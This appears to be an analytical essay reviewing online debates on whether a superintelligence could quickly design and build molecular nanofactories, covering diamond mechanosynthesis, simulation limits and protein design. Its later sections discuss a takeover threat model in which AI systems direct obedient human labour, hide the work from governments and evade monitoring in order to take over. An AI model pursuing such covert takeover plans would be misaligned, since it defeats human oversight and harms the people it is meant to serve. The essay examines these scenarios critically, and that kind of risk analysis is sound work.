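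The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s, was the main attempt to build with diamond. They planned first to place carbon atoms on diamond by mechanical force, then to build complex structures, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

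As far as titotal could tell, everything the project published was theory or computer modelling. In one paper, the researchers modelled a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A molecular tool has to bond to its cargo and then break that bond to release it. The researchers calculated that the carbon would attach to the diamond readily, releasing about 3 electronvolts, and that pulling the tool away would take about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the carbon would be more stable if it came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond.

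In their simulations, a tool containing germanium failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool always succeeded. This surprised titotal, though a reader of the LessWrong copy of the article suggested that the earlier work had neglected the atoms' vibrations. Only an experiment could settle whether the tool works reliably. The researchers also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

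The project had one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It started in 2008 with an atomic force microscope, a type of scanning probe microscope. After ten months the team had only a few blurred images of diamond. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. On silicon, researchers can often repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but never placed any carbon on diamond.

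In titotal's judgment, nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone can build them at all, and probably won't be made of diamondoid. The 60 years is a guess based largely on one project whose team never got the funding it wanted, and one team's ten months of failure is weak evidence of what thousands of researchers could do. Another reader reports that at least two private companies were still pursuing the idea in 2023. But the optimists have a worse record. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

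Yudkowsky has since mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word made people focus on the lack of known ways to build diamond. The change is reasonable, since his scenario doesn't need diamond, but diamond is the material that researchers had studied most for this purpose, so even less work supports the alternatives. A softer material would bring back the random motion that Drexler wanted to avoid, and with it the need for constant repair.

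The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the rate of human research was beside the point, because the question was whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years. He thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that physics allows a self-copying, general-purpose factory made of diamondoid, while titotal put it at 10 per cent or less. If any material was allowed, both thought there was about a 95 per cent chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than existing life is possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo's wild guess was a 50 per cent chance that somebody would build a very powerful nanofactory. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how many experiments it would take.

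### Facts that someone has to measure

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by the user dankrad, argues that nobody could get a new kind of nanobot right at the first attempt, however intelligent they were. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it and published how it behaves. Nobody has done this for the parts of a molecular machine, and existing data may not contain enough information to predict how they would behave. Physicists had to build accelerators to learn how particles behave at high energies, because ordinary measurements reveal almost nothing about that behavior.

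Testing can greatly improve the odds of building a working machine. Suppose a machine has 50 new kinds of part, each with a 90 per cent chance of working as designed. The chance that all 50 work is about 0.5 per cent. If the designer instead makes three different versions of every part, tests them all at once and keeps the ones that work, the chance of getting a complete working set rises to about 95 per cent, assuming the versions fail independently. Getting the parts to work together would take further rounds. But because even one well-planned round can help this much, it is much easier to believe that a superintelligence would need few experiments than that it would need none.

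One of dankrad's critics thought humans depend on experiments partly because we make frequent mistakes in reasoning and have to keep checking our ideas against the world. A mind that made far fewer mistakes could reason further between checks, and could combine many weak clues from old data into a firm conclusion. The critic also quoted Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* on how engineers cope with ignorance. Aircraft wings stay on even though nobody fully understands how metal fatigues, because engineers build in a margin of safety. A design could also include its own experiments, testing several arrangements and keeping whichever worked.

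The critic would not have bet at even odds on whether a superintelligence could design nanobots without first doing experiments, but would have chosen "yes" if forced. According to dankrad, even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail, because the system would lack the data to make any of them good enough.

Safety margins seem less helpful for molecular tools than for wings. Engineers learned how much margin a wing needs by breaking a lot of metal. A designer can also usually make a wing safer by making it stronger, but a molecular tool has to release its cargo as well as hold it, and a firmer grip makes release harder. The germanium tool had this problem.

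### What simulation can replace

An AI system could avoid many experiments if it could simulate its machines accurately. But the known equations are too hard to solve exactly, because electrons repel one another and an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. If each electron can be at any of 10 points along each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two have a million combinations. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

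Chemists usually avoid this with density functional theory, the method behind the calculations for the germanium tool. It works with the average density of electrons at each point instead of all their combinations. In principle this loses no accuracy, but it requires a formula whose exact form nobody knows, so chemists approximate it.

Small errors in these approximations can greatly change the predicted rate of a reaction. The rate is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier the molecules have to cross and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. The usual approximations often get the barrier wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, which changes the predicted rate about 50-fold, or by 0.2, which changes it about 2,000-fold. If two competing reactions have similar barriers, the calculation may not show which will be faster.

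A clever designer could choose reactions that don't need such precision. If the barrier to the wrong reaction is predicted to be one electronvolt higher than the barrier to the right one, an error of 0.2 electronvolts still leaves the wrong reaction more than 10 trillion times slower. So a superintelligence would only have to find enough reactions with large margins, but nobody knows whether there are enough of them to build a factory.

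In another online debate, the head of a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology said that existing simulations are far too imprecise for building with diamond and often disagree with laboratory results. Adequate methods have the n⁷ scaling mentioned earlier, so doubling the size of a molecule takes 128 times as much computation. Chemists routinely use one such method on molecules with a dozen or more atoms, so the company head exaggerated in saying that these methods can't handle anything bigger than helium. But a tool tip and the surface beneath it contain many more atoms than those molecules.

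Simulating how atoms move takes even more computation, because the simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold would require a trillion steps. If the quantum calculation for each step took one second, the whole simulation would take more than 30,000 years.

A neural network trained on the results of many quantum calculations can predict the forces between atoms far more quickly than further calculations could. Some networks also handle unfamiliar cases, such as one trained on crystals that did well on liquids and gases too. But a network reproduces any errors in the calculations it was trained on, and may add its own on new kinds of structure. An AI system could check the network against a more accurate method on a few small pieces of the machine it is designing, which would catch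 some errors but not those that appear only in larger structures.

Simulating a finished machine is often easier than simulating how to make it. If the parts are large, stiff and slow enough, their motion won't break any chemical bonds, so the designer can use methods that need much less computation. Drexler and the company head agree on this. An AI system could therefore probably design gears and arms fairly well, but the chemistry needed to build them would be a harder problem.

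### A billion years of thought

In the same debate, another participant wrote that slow human progress on a problem doesn't show that the problem is intrinsically hard. People often take a long time to find an answer that turns out to be simple, and simulation methods are still improving. A superintelligence might also find a special kind of structure that is easy to predict.

A third participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, who have perfect memories, never die and can think for a billion years. They can run effectively no interesting experiments, and their computers can perform a total of 10³⁰ operations. The participant gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of working out how to make molecular nanotechnology, and thought a superintelligence might be even more capable.

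The company head replied that the team would certainly fail, just as it could not work out how many fingers somebody was holding up behind their back. The participant answered that a similar team with only the knowledge of 1900 could probably invent the aeroplane, and perhaps the rocket, without tests. The company head considered this hindsight, because we already know that aeroplanes and rockets work and that people could build them with the tools they had.

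The comparison with the fingers is unfair, because chemists have published a great deal about how atoms bond and almost nothing about those fingers. But the company head is right that thinking can't always replace measurement. If two models fit all the existing data but make different predictions about a new tool, even a billion years of thinking may not reveal which is right. The scientists would have to find a design that would work whichever model was right.

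The thought experiment also gives the scientists far more thinking time than an AI system is likely to have. The 10,000 scientists have 10 trillion years of thinking between them, which is about 3 × 10³⁵ operations at a common but very uncertain estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. That is 300,000 times the example's computing budget of 10³⁰ operations, which would itself occupy all the world's AI chips for about two years. The scientists might solve the problem in their first thousand years, and an AI system might think much more efficiently than a brain. Still, a 40 per cent chance for the scientists doesn't imply anything like a 40 per cent chance for an AI system with a few weeks.

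The participant who proposed the example didn't consider it very important, because weaker AI systems would have made humans obsolete before anyone built such an extreme superintelligence.

### What protein folding shows

Yudkowsky replied to dankrad that people had made the same mistake about proteins. In 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict the shapes proteins fold into. He argued only that it could do so for proteins chosen to be predictable. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, predicted the shapes of most natural proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

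AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape using learned patterns that connect sequences of amino acids with their final shapes, without simulating folding. Its success is good evidence that a shape can be predictable even if nobody can calculate it from the laws of physics.

However, AlphaFold learned those patterns from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over the previous 50 years. Nobody has a similar collection for rigid molecular machines, so an AI system would have to gather the data first or find a method that needed much less. AlphaFold is also less reliable for flexible parts of proteins, and knowing a protein's shape doesn't always reveal what it will do. AlphaFold succeeded after people had done the experiments, so its success doesn't show that AI could do without them.

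Since then, researchers have learned to run the process in reverse. A program similar to image generators generates a new protein shape, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and a third predicts whether it will. By 2024, programs could also model proteins together with DNA, metals and small molecules. Proteins designed this way are often more stable than natural ones, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a designer can pick the easy cases.

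The share of designs that work varies so widely by task that a single success rate means little. A protein that only has to hold its shape or stick to a target is easier to design than an enzyme, which has to speed up a particular reaction, and a machine with several moving parts is harder still. Researchers usually test designs in batches and use the results from each batch to improve the next. Better software has reduced the number of rounds they need, but it still can't reliably pick out the one design that will work.

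A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* compares designing molecular machines to designing drugs. A drug often only has to be a block of the right shape to jam one part of a protein, and finding one is still difficult. A molecular factory would need many parts that move and fit together, and the range of possible shapes is limited because atoms come in fixed sizes.

### Drexler's route through proteins

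Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could reach molecular manufacturing by first designing proteins, then using them as machinery to position reactive molecules. Progress was disappointing for 40 years because protein design was hard. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that AI has removed this obstacle.

His claim is narrower than the title might suggest, because he says the chain of developments still needed "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein machines. He expects design to be the main bottleneck and AI to determine how quickly it is overcome. If he is right, a superintelligence would greatly speed up the work, but each generation would still have to exist before it could be used to build the next. If four more generations were needed and each took three months to make and test, the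 work would take a year even if the designs arrived instantly.

It is also unclear how soft protein machines would solve the problems of rigid ones. As titotal points out, a protein arm would be wobblier than the computer-controlled tips that researchers already use, and wouldn't obviously stop tools from sticking together. A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Software* asks why engineered proteins aren't already used more widely in ordinary industry. Companies that make hydrogen from water, for instance, use the rare metal iridium instead of engineered enzymes. Until somebody explains why, the commenter sees little point in more designs for advanced machines that nobody can make.

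Drexler himself says readers can largely set these prospects aside for now. He thinks AI-driven robotics, manufacturing and research will have broadly similar effects, and that physical technologies such as his matter less than AI itself.

### Who would do the laboratory work

The first step of Yudkowsky's scenario is the most realistic because laboratories already make proteins to order, while the later steps have no suppliers. The company head said that no laboratory was doing the relevant research on rigid machines, and that a laboratory would need years of preparation before it could start.

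This makes it hard for an AI system to work quickly and in secret. If it relies on people in laboratories, titotal argues, the work will go at a human pace. To do without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Machine learning could speed up some tasks, such as preparing microscope tips and interpreting images, but somebody would still have to order parts, clean samples and work out why experiments failed.

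Kokotajlo thought that relying on people wouldn't limit the system to their pace, because they would simply carry out its instructions. He thought that with a million superintelligences and an obedient nation, the automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps two. titotal replied by asking whether nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and why the AI systems would need nanotechnology if they could control people's minds well enough to prevent that.

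A system that controlled one country might still want nanotechnology to defeat the others, or to stop depending on human workers who could one day rebel. But titotal is right that the scenario uses one unproven capability to make another easier. Kokotajlo hadn't said the project would be secret, and he accepted that secrecy would make it harder.

Some of the work would be easy to hide, because a company designing proteins for medicine already does many of the tests that the protein stage would need. According to dankrad, the later experiments would be much harder to disguise, because they would have to involve the new machines. Governments could watch for them, as they watch for work on nuclear weapons. This monitoring would protect less if nanotechnology became a normal industry, or if capable robots and highly automated factories let an AI system run experiments without involving many people.

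### How far each part of the claim holds

A superintelligence could probably design useful new proteins, and perhaps the moving parts of rigid machines, much faster than people can. It probably couldn't design a complete nanofactory from published work alone, because nobody knows which building reactions would work reliably enough.

Designing and building molecular machines would almost certainly require some experiments. For protein machines, a few large, well-planned rounds of experiments might be enough, since software already predicts protein shapes well. No one has made enough progress with rigid machines to estimate how many rounds they would take.

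Manufacturing looks like the slowest part. Proteins are available now, but each later generation of machines would need tools that don't exist yet and that faster thinking alone can't build. Going from the first proteins to a working nanofactory in a year would be remarkably fast, and doing it in a few weeks is very hard to believe without a discovery that removes most of the intermediate steps.

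A small protein project could stay secret for a while, but a large programme to build rigid machines probably couldn't, unless people had been persuaded to welcome it or already obeyed the system running it. Kokotajlo thinks that if the work took ten years or more, the AI systems would probably have found a better way to take over.
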